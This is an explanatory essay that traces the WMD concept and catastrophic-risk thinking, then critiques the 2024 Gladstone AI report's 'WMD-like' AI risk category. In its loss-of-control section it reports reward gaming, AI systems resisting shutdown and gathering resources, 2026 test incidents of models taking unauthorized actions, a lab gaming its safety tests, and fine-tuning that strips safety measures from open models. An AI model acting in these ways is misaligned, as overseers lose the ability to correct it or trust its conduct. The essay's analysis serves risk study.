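# WMD-like and WMD-enabling catastrophic risks from advanced AI: what the category means and why it was proposed

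## What "weapon of mass destruction" and "catastrophic risk" meant before AI

Advanced artificial intelligence could cause disaster in at least two ways that involve or resemble weapons of mass destruction (WMD). It could help someone make, obtain or use an existing type of weapon, such as a nerve agent or an engineered virus. Or an AI system could itself do damage on that scale if people misuse it or lose control of it. In a 2024 report commissioned by the US State Department, the company Gladstone AI called these dangers "WMD-enabling" and "WMD-like" risks and counted both as catastrophic, up to and including human extinction.

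The names combine two older vocabularies. Diplomats developed the vocabulary of "weapons of mass destruction" after the Second World War to classify weapons for disarmament talks. Philosophers and risk researchers developed the vocabulary of "catastrophic risk", mostly since 2000, to classify disasters by size. The two groups were working on different problems, and much of the later argument about AI comes from mismatches between their vocabularies.

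### The disarmament term

The phrase "weapons of mass destruction" is older than the atomic bomb. Cosmo Gordon Lang, the Archbishop of Canterbury, spoke in 1937 of "all the new weapons of mass destruction", with the air raids on Spain and China in mind. The phrase entered diplomatic use on 15 November 1945, when Harry Truman, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada, issued a joint declaration on atomic energy. They asked the United Nations for a commission to work out how states could get rid of atomic weapons and "all other major weapons adaptable to mass destruction". The General Assembly repeated those words in its first resolution, in January 1946, which created the UN Atomic Energy Commission before anyone had settled what the other weapons were.

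In 1947 the UN Security Council set up a Commission for Conventional Armaments and barred it from matters that belonged to the Atomic Energy Commission, so its members had to decide which weapons those were. On 12 August 1948 they resolved that WMD meant nuclear explosives, weapons that spread radioactive material, and deadly chemical or biological weapons, along with any future weapons whose characteristics were "comparable in destructive effect" to the atomic bomb or the others on the list.

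That last clause is the one that matters for AI, and it is looser than it looks. An effect comparable to the atomic bomb's means tens of thousands of deaths from a single device, but an effect comparable to a lethal chemical weapon's can be far smaller. The Iraqi gas attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988, among the worst ever on civilians, killed up to 5,000 people and took many aircraft to carry out. The commission set no numerical threshold and did not say who would decide whether a new weapon qualified. It did require that the invention be a weapon and that its effect be destructive, so one that wrecked an economy but left people and buildings unharmed would not obviously qualify.

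The clause came up again in 1975, when the Soviet Union proposed a treaty against new types of WMD in general, including ones not yet invented. Western governments replied that no one could verify a ban on unspecified weapons, and that states should negotiate about a new weapon once someone could describe it. In December 1977 the General Assembly reaffirmed the 1948 definition, and the subject has stayed on its agenda since.

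Belarus now sponsors the resolution on new types of WMD, which is reintroduced every three years. In early November 2026, the Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, passed it with 177 votes in favour. That figure comes from *UN adopted Belarus' resolution on preventing development of new types of WMD*, a report by the Belarusian state outlet SB News that relies on the country's Foreign Ministry and doesn't give the number of votes against. China, Russia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan were among the 20 co-sponsors.

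No weapon has yet entered the WMD category through the future-weapons clause. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva is responsible for identifying new types of WMD and recommending talks on them, but it works by consensus and has negotiated no treaty since the nuclear test ban of 1996. Even radiological weapons, which have been on the list from the start, lack a treaty of their own. In 2023 the General Assembly passed a new resolution against their use by 164 votes to 4, with Russia, Iran, Syria and North Korea opposed, according to the United Nations press service.

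### Six families of definition

Governments later used the term in ways very different from what the 1948 commission meant. The confusion became an administrative problem in January 2005, when US Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld put Strategic Command in charge of coordinating the Pentagon's work against WMD. Officials needed a definition to know what the command was responsible for, but the department had several, which contradicted one another and the White House's.

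Seth Carus of the National Defense University collected them. His 2006 survey found over 40, as the political scientist Enemark (2011), in *Farewell to WMD*, noted. By the revised edition, Carus (2012), in *Defining "Weapons of Mass Destruction" (Revised)*, had more than 50 with some official or semi-official standing, although the university's online summary still carries the older count. He sorted most of them into six families:

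1. Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons (NBC).
2. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN), the usual abbreviation today for the four recognised kinds of WMD. A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.
3. CBRN weapons plus high explosives (CBRNE).
4. CBRN weapons, but only those that can cause mass destruction or mass casualties.
5. Any weapon that kills or destroys on a massive scale, whatever its type.
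6. Weapons of mass destruction "or effect", a wording that also takes in means of mass disruption such as cyberattacks.

A list of weapon types is easy to apply, but it gives odd results for attacks that kill few or no people. If every chemical or biological weapon counts, so does an envelope of ricin that harms no one. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, in the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed 14 people. That was a terrible crime, but "mass destruction" seems the wrong name for it.

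Including explosives makes the legal definition of WMD much broader. The federal statute on the use of WMD covers any "destructive device", which the criminal code defines elsewhere to include bombs, mines, grenades and rockets with more than four ounces of propellant. This definition covers weapons that ordinary infantry platoons carry. In 2013 prosecutors charged the surviving Boston Marathon bomber with using a WMD, a pressure cooker packed with explosive, in an attack that killed three people. Presumably nobody at the FBI thought a pressure cooker was comparable to a hydrogen bomb, but the charge was useful to prosecutors because it carries heavy penalties.

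Defining WMD by effect excludes grenades but requires a casualty threshold, which legislators have been reluctant to set. In a 1996 law on defence against WMD, Congress defined them as weapons that could kill or seriously injure "a significant number of people" through poison, disease or radiation, but didn't specify how many people that meant. Effects also depend on the target, the weather and luck, so the same canister might count as a WMD if used in a stadium but not in a field.

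A definition based only on effect would include weapons that the diplomats of 1948 deliberately left in the conventional category. American bombers killed about 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night in March 1945 with ordinary incendiaries, and the hijackers of September 2001 killed almost 3,000 with airliners. The argument that armed drone swarms are WMD, discussed below, needs a definition by effect because nothing in a drone swarm is chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear.

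General Richard Myers, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, broadened the term furthest. In the 2004 National Military Strategy he used "WMD/E", for weapons of mass destruction or effect, and included "asymmetrical" weapons that rely more on disruption than on physical destruction. His example was a cyberattack on American commercial information systems, which might do more economic or psychological damage than a small release of a lethal agent. The comparison is reasonable, but if disruption is enough to qualify, it is hard to see what would exclude a bank run or a long power cut. The Pentagon tried this category, which included harmful software, two decades before Gladstone AI wrote of WMD-like risk, but did not stick with it.

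### Fentanyl, December 2025

The latest official stretching of the term concerns a substance that kills in great numbers but that hardly anyone uses as a weapon. On 15 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14367, which appears in the Federal Register as *Designating Fentanyl as a Weapon of Mass Destruction* (2025). Trump argued in it that illicit fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, is "closer to a chemical weapon than a narcotic", since two milligrams, the weight of 10 to 15 grains of table salt, can kill. The designation also covers the drug's core precursors, among them piperidone, as Brookings pointed out in *Will designating fentanyl as a WMD misfire?*

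Beck (2025), in *Executive Order Designates Fentanyl as Weapon of Mass Destruction*, drew attention to the order's further argument, about terrorism, which is that adversaries might use the drug in a concentrated, large-scale attack. This is not absurd, since more than 120 hostages died in 2002 when Russian forces pumped an aerosol of fentanyl-type drugs into a Moscow theatre to end a siege. But the argument gives no reason for a new designation, because a weapon of that sort was already a WMD. Lethal chemical weapons are on the 1948 list, and under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose.

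The order extends the label to the drug trade, in which sellers want their customers alive and the deaths come one dose at a time. The label has practical consequences. Trump told the defense secretary and the attorney general to determine whether the threat from fentanyl justifies military support for law enforcement. Human Rights Watch, in *Trump Labels Fentanyl 'Weapon of Mass Destruction'* (2025), warned that the order could lead to militarized policing and abusive military action. Beck also discussed the designation alongside the ongoing controversy over US military strikes on boats that the administration accused of trafficking. Anyone who wants to classify AI as a WMD should expect the label to bring similar powers with it, even if the comparison is poor.

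### The case against the term

In *Arms Control Today* in 1998, Wolfgang Panofsky, a Stanford physicist and longtime government adviser on arms control, objected that the concept of weapons of mass destruction lumps unlike weapons together. Nuclear weapons destroy more than the others, and there is no real defence against them. Troops with masks and suits can fight on through a chemical attack. Biological weapons can in principle kill as many people as nuclear ones, but their results are much harder to predict. Governments that group all of these under one name tend to start treating them alike. Panofsky worried in particular that the United States would keep nuclear weapons as a response to chemical and biological ones. That would give other states a reason to want nuclear weapons too, which would encourage proliferation, the spread of a dangerous technology to more states, groups or individuals.

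Some older estimates allow a rough check. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment, which then advised the US Congress, compared what one missile warhead might do to an unprotected city:

| Warhead | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|
| 300 kg of sarin | 60 to 200 |
| 30 kg of anthrax spores | 30,000 to 100,000 |
| Nuclear bomb of 12.5 kilotons, about the size of Hiroshima's | 23,000 to 80,000 |

These are calculations with generous assumptions about how well the anthrax would spread, and no one should lean on the exact figures. Still, the gap between sarin and the other two is a factor of several hundred. Panofsky was right about chemistry. On biology the estimates are kinder to the usual category than he was, at least for an attacker who can solve the problem of dispersal. (Whether AI could help with that kind of problem is a large part of the later argument about biological weapons.)

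The best-known example of this complaint is the Iraq war. Before the 2003 invasion, there were grounds to suspect that Saddam Hussein still had chemical weapons, but much weaker grounds to suspect an active nuclear programme. Because "weapon of mass destruction" covered both, evidence of chemical weapons sounded like evidence of a nuclear programme. Joseph Cirincione, Jessica Mathews and George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace concluded in 2004 that US officials had treated three very different threats as one, which distorted the weighing of the war's costs and benefits. After the invasion, American forces found some old, degraded chemical munitions but no active weapons programmes.

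Officials got the facts wrong, and they could have done so with more exact words, so the term "WMD" does not by itself explain the war. But its vagueness made their mistaken claims more persuasive. Enemark wanted officials and scholars to stop using the term altogether, though he admitted that it was well entrenched. He counted ten uses in the Pentagon's 2010 Nuclear Posture Review alone.

Carus disagreed, arguing that the confusion over the term is mostly within the United States. Diplomats have used a settled definition since 1948, and states have relied on it in treaties and UN resolutions, so a government that drops the term or invents its own definition will cause trouble for itself abroad. He recommended that the Pentagon return to a definition consistent with the UN's.

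This seems a good answer to the charge of vagueness. It answers Panofsky's complaint less well, because a settled list can still group sarin with the hydrogen bomb. It also works better for the listed weapons than for future ones. Everyone agrees that the 1948 definition allows for future weapons, but states have never applied that clause. Anyone who calls AI "WMD-like" therefore relies on that clause while invoking the seriousness of the settled part of the definition.

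### Catastrophe and extinction

Risk researchers defined catastrophic risk by the size of the disaster, whatever its cause, so the term covered asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions, natural pandemics and nuclear war.

The standard early collection is *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković. It loosely defines a global catastrophic risk as one that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. An event that caused 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage, such as a major earthquake, would not qualify. One that caused 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of losses would, even if some regions escaped. The editors deliberately left the range between these figures vague. Covid-19 qualifies, since the World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. Hiroshima, with perhaps 140,000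 dead by the end of 1945, falls in the vague range, so a single use of the weapon that gave WMD its meaning may not qualify. The Tokyo subway attack falls far below that range.

An existential risk is worse still. Bostrom defined it in 2002 as a risk whose outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Toby Ord, another philosopher, defined it more simply in *The Precipice* (2020) as a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest case, but Ord also included a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover, and a permanent dystopia, in which humanity survives but cannot escape a terrible state of affairs.

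The usual argument for naming extinction separately from a catastrophe that kills 10 million people goes back to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greatest difference between peace and the war with survivors. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because survivors could rebuild and have descendants for a very long time. His conclusion depends on giving weight to people who might never exist, which many philosophers refuse to do. They can still consider extinction the worst of the three outcomes, since it kills the most people, but they have less reason to treat it as a separate category.

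WMDs and existential risks are different categories, as Ord's estimates show. He put the chance that nuclear war destroys humanity's potential within the next century at about 1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 10 for AI whose goals do not match human ones. He offered these as rough personal judgements, and another careful person could easily differ from any of them by a factor of ten. The estimates help explain the later debate, in which people who share Ord's outlook and call AI "WMD-like" often believe it is more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and make the comparison because governments already understand those weapons.

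The US Congress brought the researchers' vocabulary into law with the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which it passed as part of that year's defence bill. The Act defines a global catastrophic risk as a risk of events grave enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". It defines an existential risk as only the potential for human extinction, leaving out the unrecoverable collapse and permanent dystopia that Ord includes. A world in which AI systems kept people alive but permanently out of power would therefore be an existential catastrophe for Ord, but not under the Act's definition. Congress did not adopt the 2008 figures or any others. Legislators who have since written numbers into AI laws have set them far below 10 million deaths.

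Congress also required the Department of Homeland Security to assess a list of such risks: pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, severe and sudden climate change, and "intentional or accidental" threats from emerging technologies. RAND, the research organisation that carried out the assessment in 2024, examined AI as the emerging technology. The words "or accidental" have no counterpart in the disarmament tradition, which assumes that a WMD has an owner and uses treaties to restrict what owners may build, keep or use. A catastrophe is defined only by how bad the outcome is, so it can happen without an owner or an enemy. An AI system that escapes its developers' control therefore fits easily under the 2022 act but only awkwardly under the 1948 definition.

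Help with existing weapons raises a different difficulty, because the AI is only one contribution among several. A language model that explains a step in making sarin is neither a weapon nor a catastrophe. The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much better someone does a harmful task with AI than with other available means, such as a search engine. Researchers look for uplift mainly in frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. If AI gave someone a large uplift towards a weapon such as sarin that killed a few dozen people, the weapon would be on almost any list of WMD types, but the harm would fall far short of a global catastrophe.

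## The 2024 report for the US State Department that named the category

The terms "WMD-like" and "WMD-enabling" became widely known on 11 March 2024, when Gladstone AI, a four-person company, released an action plan it had written for the US State Department. Its authors were the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who had founded several AI start-ups, and Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official. The plan, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), proposed a new licensing agency, a legal limit on the computing power companies may use to train a model, and an international body to spread similar rules abroad.

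### From GPT-3 to the State Department

The Harris brothers told VentureBeat that they first had doubts in 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, and became serious about them a year later with GPT-3. GPT-3 was more than ten times the size of any earlier language model and could do many tasks after seeing only a few examples. The brothers took this to mean that developers could keep making AI more capable largely by making it bigger. They left their company, spent a year on research and briefings, and by 2021 were explaining the danger to American officials.

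The brothers told TIME that officials at many of the early briefings agreed the risks were significant but said some other team or department was responsible for them (*U.S. Must Move 'Decisively' to Avert 'Extinction-Level' Threat From AI*, 2024). In late 2021 they found an office that would take the subject on, the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, where teams work across the government on WMD risks (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and public excitement about AI began, the bureau invited bids for a report that could help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone won the contract, worth $250,000.

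Gladstone first delivered *Survey of AI Technologies and AI R&D Trajectories* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2023), a review of the technology and its dangers, in November 2023. The action plan followed on 26 February 2024, after thirteen months of work and conversations with more than 200 people, including officials in the United States, Britain and Canada, staff of cloud and AI companies, and security specialists. Jeremie Harris told GZERO Media, in *Avoiding extinction*, that Gladstone had also sought out sceptics and held workshops where WMD experts from across the US government looked for flaws in its analysis and recommendations.

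The authors consulted a lot of people for the money, but they chose people they already knew to be important in the field. A sample picked that way can show that a worry exists inside the AI companies, but not how many people share it.

The authors state on the first page that their views are not those of the State Department or the US government. A State Department official also told this to CNN's Matt Egan, who reported it in *AI could pose 'extinction-level' threat to humans and the US must intervene*. The label therefore comes from a contractor. Headlines about a report "commissioned by the State Department" were accurate, but they probably made it seem more authoritative than it was.

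### How far the client explains the wording

The rest of this paragraph is inferred from the circumstances. The bureau wanted to know whether AI belonged on a list with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Finding that AI was "WMD-like" would have answered that question, which a general finding of danger would not have done. The "WMD-enabling" half of the label fit the bureau's existing mandate, because the bureau already has a reason to care if someone makes a nerve agent, with or without AI. It would need a wider mandate to work on AI systems that do the damage themselves, so the "WMD-like" half needed more justification.

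The audience may have mattered too. In *On the Gladstone Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) strongly endorsed advice from the full plan's chapter on educating policymakers. He wrote that almost everyone in national security can only imagine specific, tangible scenarios, and that many can only imagine a foreign enemy. He concluded that one has to stress such threats when talking to them, even though he thought most of the risk lay elsewhere. The term "weapon of mass destruction" brings to mind a tangible threat of this kind.

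Some evidence suggests that the nonproliferation mandate does not fully explain the category. The State Department's International Security Advisory Board also wrote a report on AI for the under secretary who oversees the nonproliferation bureau. The board had much the same client but mostly used existing categories. ExecutiveGov reported that its headings included nuclear weapons and proliferation, biological and chemical threats, and autonomous weapon systems. The mandate also does little to explain why the Harris brothers and Beall gave half of their attention to loss of control, which involves no proliferating state or terrorist. *An Action Plan to increase the safety and security of advanced AI*, as quoted by beSpacific, describes the subject of the commission as "weaponized and misaligned AI", where misaligned AI means systems whose goals differ from the ones their developers intended.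 The client probably explains the label better than it explains the worries behind it, which the Harris brothers and Beall had before they found the client.

### The sentence and its footnote

The executive summary opens by claiming that recent progress in AI "is also creating entirely new categories" of WMD-like and WMD-enabling catastrophic risks, but it defines neither term. The glossary in the authors' earlier survey has six entries, none of them on WMD. Mowshowitz summarised the full plan's passage on weaponization as the claim that AI could become "akin to or enable WMD", and he mentioned no definition.

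Any reading of the terms is therefore an interpretation. In the most natural one, "enabling" means that the AI helps with a recognised weapon, and "like" means that the AI itself does comparable harm.

Harris and colleagues' own usage supports this reading only loosely. In the survey, they wrote of "WMD-level risks" from weaponization, accidents or loss of control, so the category seems to include accidents. A few paragraphs later, they wrote that the next generation of systems will lead to "WMD-like risks if and when they are weaponized", which may exclude accidents. Elsewhere they called AI a "WMD-like technology" because a third party can adapt a model for a few hundred dollars, which concerns how easily AI spreads rather than how much it destroys. They also compared AI with "other WMDs", which implies that AI is already one.

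Sorting the survey's examples by the reading above gives this:

| What the authors feared | Where it fits |
|---|---|
| AI helps to design or carry out a biological or chemical attack | WMD-enabling |
| AI helps a buyer get round export controls on nuclear or other restricted technology | WMD-enabling, when the technology is for a WMD |
| AI finds new chemistry or materials that make new types of weapon possible | WMD-enabling for a listed type; otherwise a case for the 1948 clause on future weapons |
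| An AI-run cyberattack cripples the power grid | WMD-like, if enough people die |
| Drone swarms attack people | WMD-like, if enough people die |
| An AI system resists being switched off and gathers resources | WMD-like, with no attacker |
| AI floods a country with disinformation, or manipulates people psychologically | Hard to place under either |

Disinformation fits the category only if mass disruption counts as mass destruction. The Pentagon treated it that way in 2004, when it used the term "weapons of mass destruction or effect", but later stopped.

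The words "entirely new" fit at most the WMD-like half of the label. Governments have worried about WMD-enabling technology for as long as they have controlled exports of centrifuge parts and chemical precursors. AI might add a tool that enables several kinds of WMD at once and that people can copy for free. Such a tool could well be worse than a centrifuge, but nonproliferation officials know this category of risk well. The present tense is also too strong. VentureBeat, summarising the full plan, reported that no AI system could yet fully accomplish the attacks in question, though there were early signs of progress. The authors had been more careful in the survey, where they wrote that AI "will plausibly introduce" WMD-level risks over the next four years.

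The survey also contains a good argument against leading with weapons. It argues that the risk of weaponization encourages an arms race, because each state wants the weapon before its rivals, while the risk of losing control encourages cooperation, because the developer is exposed to it along with everyone else. It therefore recommends emphasizing loss of control in talks with other countries. Four months later, however, the same authors put "weapons of mass destruction" in the first sentence of a plan that ends in a treaty.

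In the footnote to the sentence, the authors explain "catastrophic risks" as the risks of "catastrophic events", and count human extinction as the most extreme of these. This explanation is circular and sets no minimum severity, so it is unclear whether it covers an event that killed a hundred people, or one that killed nobody but wiped out a few banks.

The gap matters when anyone tries to estimate a probability. Gladstone asked AI experts at leading labs for the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" during 2024. Egan reported that the answers ranged from 4% to 20%. Gladstone warned that they were informal and probably biased. As estimates of the chance of extinction within the year, they would be implausibly high. Mowshowitz considered a much lower threshold, at least a thousand deaths or $200 billion in damage, and put his own estimate for that near the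 bottom of the range. He also wondered whether an AI effort that decided the presidential election would count, since elections also have global and irreversible effects. Nothing that clearly qualified happened in 2024, but this is a weak test of the estimates, because even a 20% chance of an incident would leave an 80% chance of none.

### Four references for one sentence

Behind the claim about new categories of risk stand four references, and they are an odd collection.

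The first is the risk chapter of the authors' own survey, so it isn't independent support, but it leads the reader to a long bibliography. The authors say there that the bibliography includes blog posts and other work without peer review because private companies do much of the leading research and often publish it informally, which is a fair description of the field.

The next source is a 2019 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which proves that for idealised decision-makers in many environments, the best strategy for most goals keeps options open. This theorem is relevant to loss of control only if real AI systems resemble those decision-makers, and it is not relevant to weapons.

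The third is an August 2022 tweet in which Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that malware would become "extremely bad" in one to two years. This is only an informed person's forecast. The last is July 2023 testimony to a Senate subcommittee by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who warned about AI help with biological weapons. Of the four, it comes nearest to direct evidence for the WMD-enabling half of the category because Amodei drew on tests that Anthropic had run with specialists, though he was describing his own company's unpublished results.

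Of the four references, one is to the authors' own work, two are to executives of the same company, and one is to mathematical work. None of them proposes or defends the comparison with WMD as a category. The sentence may still be true, and a summary can be brief, but the case has to rest on the argument that follows.

### The argument

The authors do not number their premises, but one can set out the reasoning of the executive summary like this:

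1. The leading AI companies intend or expect to build AI that outperforms people across the board, by 2030 or sooner.
2. People could turn such AI into a weapon, or its developers could lose control of it.
3. Competition leads the companies to put speed ahead of safety and security.
4. Poor security and openly released models spread the capability to others, which makes both weaponization and loss of control more likely.
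5. The worst outcomes are extreme and irreversible.
6. AI moves faster than ordinary policymaking.

The authors conclude that the US government must step in now, with measures strict enough to leave a wide margin of safety.

Nobody disputes the companies' intentions, which they advertise, but their forecasts are weaker evidence. According to Egan, the full plan notes that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia had all said that AGI could arrive by 2028. All four raise money or sell chips on that prospect. Mowshowitz says the authors reply that the engineers are in the best position to know, and that a rule aimed only at far more capable models would impose little burden if progress stalled. He accepted this, but pointed out that the burden would be small only if regulators set the thresholds high enough.

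In November 2023, the survey reported that researchers at leading labs thought systems developed in the next 12 to 36 months might be able to carry out catastrophic malware attacks, assist in bioweapon design and direct swarms of humanlike agents. It said at least some of this was "very likely" to come true within three years, a period that ended in November 2026. The forecast about hacking looks much better than sceptics at the time would have guessed. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused training to investigate incidents in which their models, during tests of their cyber capabilities, took unauthorized actions that caused or could have caused real-world harm.

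On weaponization, the survey argues that dangerous abilities come with useful ones. OpenAI did not design GPT-4 to write malware, but GPT-4 could do so because it had learned to write code. That seems right, and it explains why a company can't simply leave out the dangerous abilities. The survey also makes a much stronger claim, that in the extreme case someone could type a command to crash the North American electrical grid and get a response good enough to succeed. Its cases from 2023 were malware design, election interference and impersonation scams. These show that people will misuse AI, which few people doubted, but they don't show whether the harm can grow by the several orders of magnitude needed for a comparison with WMD.

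The case for loss of control has more steps. Developers cannot write down exactly what they want, so they train AI on a stand-in measure, and the AI finds ways to score well without doing what they meant. In a boat-racing game, an OpenAI system learned to circle and smash into walls for points instead of finishing the race. Even with the right measure, a system may learn the wrong goal. Another game-playing system learned to run to the corner where the coin had always been, and ignored the coin once the researchers moved it. Finally, a system can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on, holds more resources and keeps its goal unchanged. The authors conclude from this that an unrestricted system of superhuman ability "will necessarily cause large-scale physical destruction as a side effect".

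The boat and coin examples come from real experiments. Theory and some simple simulations support the step about resources. Nothing in the survey supports "necessarily", and the authors write "may" and "could" in most other places. Mowshowitz, who is more worried than most, thought the plan understated the problem in one respect, since people might deliberately hand control to AI because competitors who did so were winning. In the 2026 incidents, AI systems did things their developers had not authorised. The developers could still stop the training, though, whereas in the plan's scenario they can't.

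Polls of experts don't establish how likely any of this is. Fortune cites a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research group, in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. When the question named loss of control as the cause, the figure rose to 10%. A disaster from one cause can't be more likely than the same disaster from any cause, so the survey mostly shows that many researchers take the possibility seriously but have not thought hard about how likely it is.

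The authors based the claim about competition on what employees told them in private. TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* gave examples from the plan. One employee attributed a lax approach to safety to a wish not to slow the work down. Another feared that their lab could not contain an AGI it expected to build soon. An expert with direct knowledge of one lab said it was gaming its safety tests. A developer who knows the questions in advance can adjust a model to pass them. Jeremie Harris said Gladstone had become a "de-facto clearing house" for such concerns.

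That method is useful for finding out what people worry about, but it is a poor way to measure how common those worries are. Mowshowitz believed the report's overall picture but criticized its evidence. A few alarming quotations from some 200 conversations might reflect only the views of the most frightened people, and he wanted to know what share of those interviewed thought their lab was unprepared. In July 2026, according to Fortune, more than 1,300 employees of leading labs, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. The letter is much better evidence of widespread concern than anonymous quotations are. Pauses in training followed, partly in response to the letter, and they count somewhat against the strong form of the claim, that competition always overrides caution.

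AI can spread through theft or open release. The authors judged that many labs could not withstand a sustained effort by a skilled attacker to steal their models, and that such attempts were likely to succeed "if they have not already". Days before the plan came out, as WORLD noted in *Report commissioned by Biden administration gives dire warning about AI*, the Justice Department charged a Chinese national with trying to steal AI secrets for two Chinese companies. The alleged target was secrets rather than a complete model, and Mowshowitz found it strange that no stolen model from a leading lab had turned up. He guessed that nobody had yet made a serious attempt. The survey's one clear case is Meta's LLaMA, which someone posted online after Meta gave it to selected researchers in 2023.

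The point about open release has held up best. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can modify it at home. The survey cites experiments in which researchers removed a model's safety measures by training it further, in one case by accident and for less than a dollar of computing. Nobody can recall the weights once they are public. In 2023 the survey estimated that open models were perhaps nine months behind comparable closed ones. By 2026 the lag was "only a few months", according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which proposes a tiered approach to open release. How bad this is depends on what the open models can do. Meta released the weights of a model roughly as good as GPT-4 in July 2024, and no catastrophe has followed.

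The report's argument depends most on the premise of irreversibility, which gets the least discussion. Extinction is irreversible by definition, and so is the publication of a model's weights. Engineers can repair a crippled power grid, though lives and money are lost. Because the footnote sets no lower limit on harm, "catastrophic risk" covers both extinction and a grid failure. The report can then draw its evidence from the least severe harms, where AI already helps criminals, and justify drastic measures by the most severe. This isn't deceptive, and a small chance of extinction might justify a great deal. But the argument then needs an estimate of that chance, and the report lists the degree of risk as highly uncertain.

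The plan's own history illustrates how slow policymaking is. The bureau put out its tender before ChatGPT existed and received the plan sixteen months later. Congress had passed no law on advanced AI by then, and more than two years later, in June 2026, members were circulating drafts. Slowness alone doesn't justify haste, because governments that act quickly may also act badly. Mowshowitz thought the best objections to regulating AI were this risk and the danger that large companies would bend the rules to their advantage. He wished the plan had addressed both, but he sided with it anyway.

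### What the authors wanted done

The report's measures fall into five "lines of effort". For the first one to three years, the executive branch would use its existing powers to set up an observatory to follow AI development, interim safety rules for developers, a task force, and export controls on the AI supply chain. The government would also train officials, plan for emergencies and fund safety research during this period. (TIME pointed out that Gladstone's main business was briefing officials about AI.) Congress would then create a permanent regulator, the Frontier AI Systems Administration, and rules on civil and criminal liability. Finally, the United States would seek a treaty, with an International AI Agency to verify compliance and a group of allied suppliers to control the trade in advanced chips.

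The most radical item was a legal ceiling on training. Developers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. The plan has four tiers, with stricter rules as the number rises, and the example figures that Mowshowitz found in it were far lower than he could accept:

| Tier | What follows for the developer | Example starting point in the plan | Mowshowitz's counter-offer |
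|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Must check the model on a standard knowledge test, and a score of 70% moves it to tier 3 | 10²³ operations | 10²⁴ |
| 3 | Must meet safety and security conditions and keep the weights secret | 10²⁴ | at least 10²⁵, more likely 10²⁶ |
| 4 | May not train the model for now | 10²⁵ | at least 10²⁷, more likely 10²⁸ |

Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, according to an outside estimate. These figures would have put it in the forbidden tier, though it had already been on sale for a year. A co-author replied in the comments under Mowshowitz's post that all the numbers were "solely examples" of how a regulator could work out consistent thresholds, and that any concrete figure would be out of date within months. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but warned that people would treat the figures as proposals anyway. TIME had presented the ceiling as an example and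 described it as just above the level of GPT-4 and Google's Gemini.

The regulator would start from a "breakout timeline" when choosing its thresholds. The term comes from nuclear diplomacy, where it means the time a state would need to make enough material for one bomb. Harris and colleagues define it for AI as the time an actor would need to train a system equal to the current best from scratch. Their example regime is designed to keep that time at 18 months for a model like GPT-4, even under worst-case assumptions.

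By a rough calculation, this would require the regulator to keep any unlicensed actor below about a thousand Nvidia H100s, the leading AI chip of early 2024. Eighteen months is about 4.7 × 10⁷ seconds, so an actor that needs at least that long for 2 × 10²⁵ operations can do no more than about 4 × 10¹⁷ a second. An H100 does perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in practice. Meta alone expected to own 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024. If someone finds a training method that needs half the operations, the same thousand chips could finish the training in nine months.

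The authors anticipated this last problem. TIME quotes them as conceding that limits on computing power might become altogether impractical if algorithms keep improving. They suggested that the regulator could consider blocking the publication of research that makes training more efficient, but granted that this might hurt American companies and prove unworkable. Some readers of Mowshowitz's post added that a legal limit on operations would itself push researchers to achieve more with fewer operations.

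The report recommended that the government "urgently" consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with prison for offenders. The plan would also let the regulator suspend licences in an emergency, or halt AI development in general. Companies could sue afterwards for their losses if the halt turned out to have been unjustified. These powers suit a danger that can't wait for a court order, such as a leaking reactor, but they would give an agency a great deal of power based on a term that nobody has defined.

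### How people received it

The White House neither endorsed nor rebutted the plan. Its spokesperson, Robyn Patterson, pointed CNN to the executive order on AI that President Biden had signed the previous October. That order required developers to report very large training runs to the government but did not forbid any.

Greg Allen, who directed a centre on AI at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, drew the same contrast. He told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to ban training above a threshold, and so far it has not. Its policy was to attach transparency duties to large models, not to outlaw them, and he thought only an outside shock would change that. Allen was responding to a summary of the proposal, and he questioned its prospects more than its merits.

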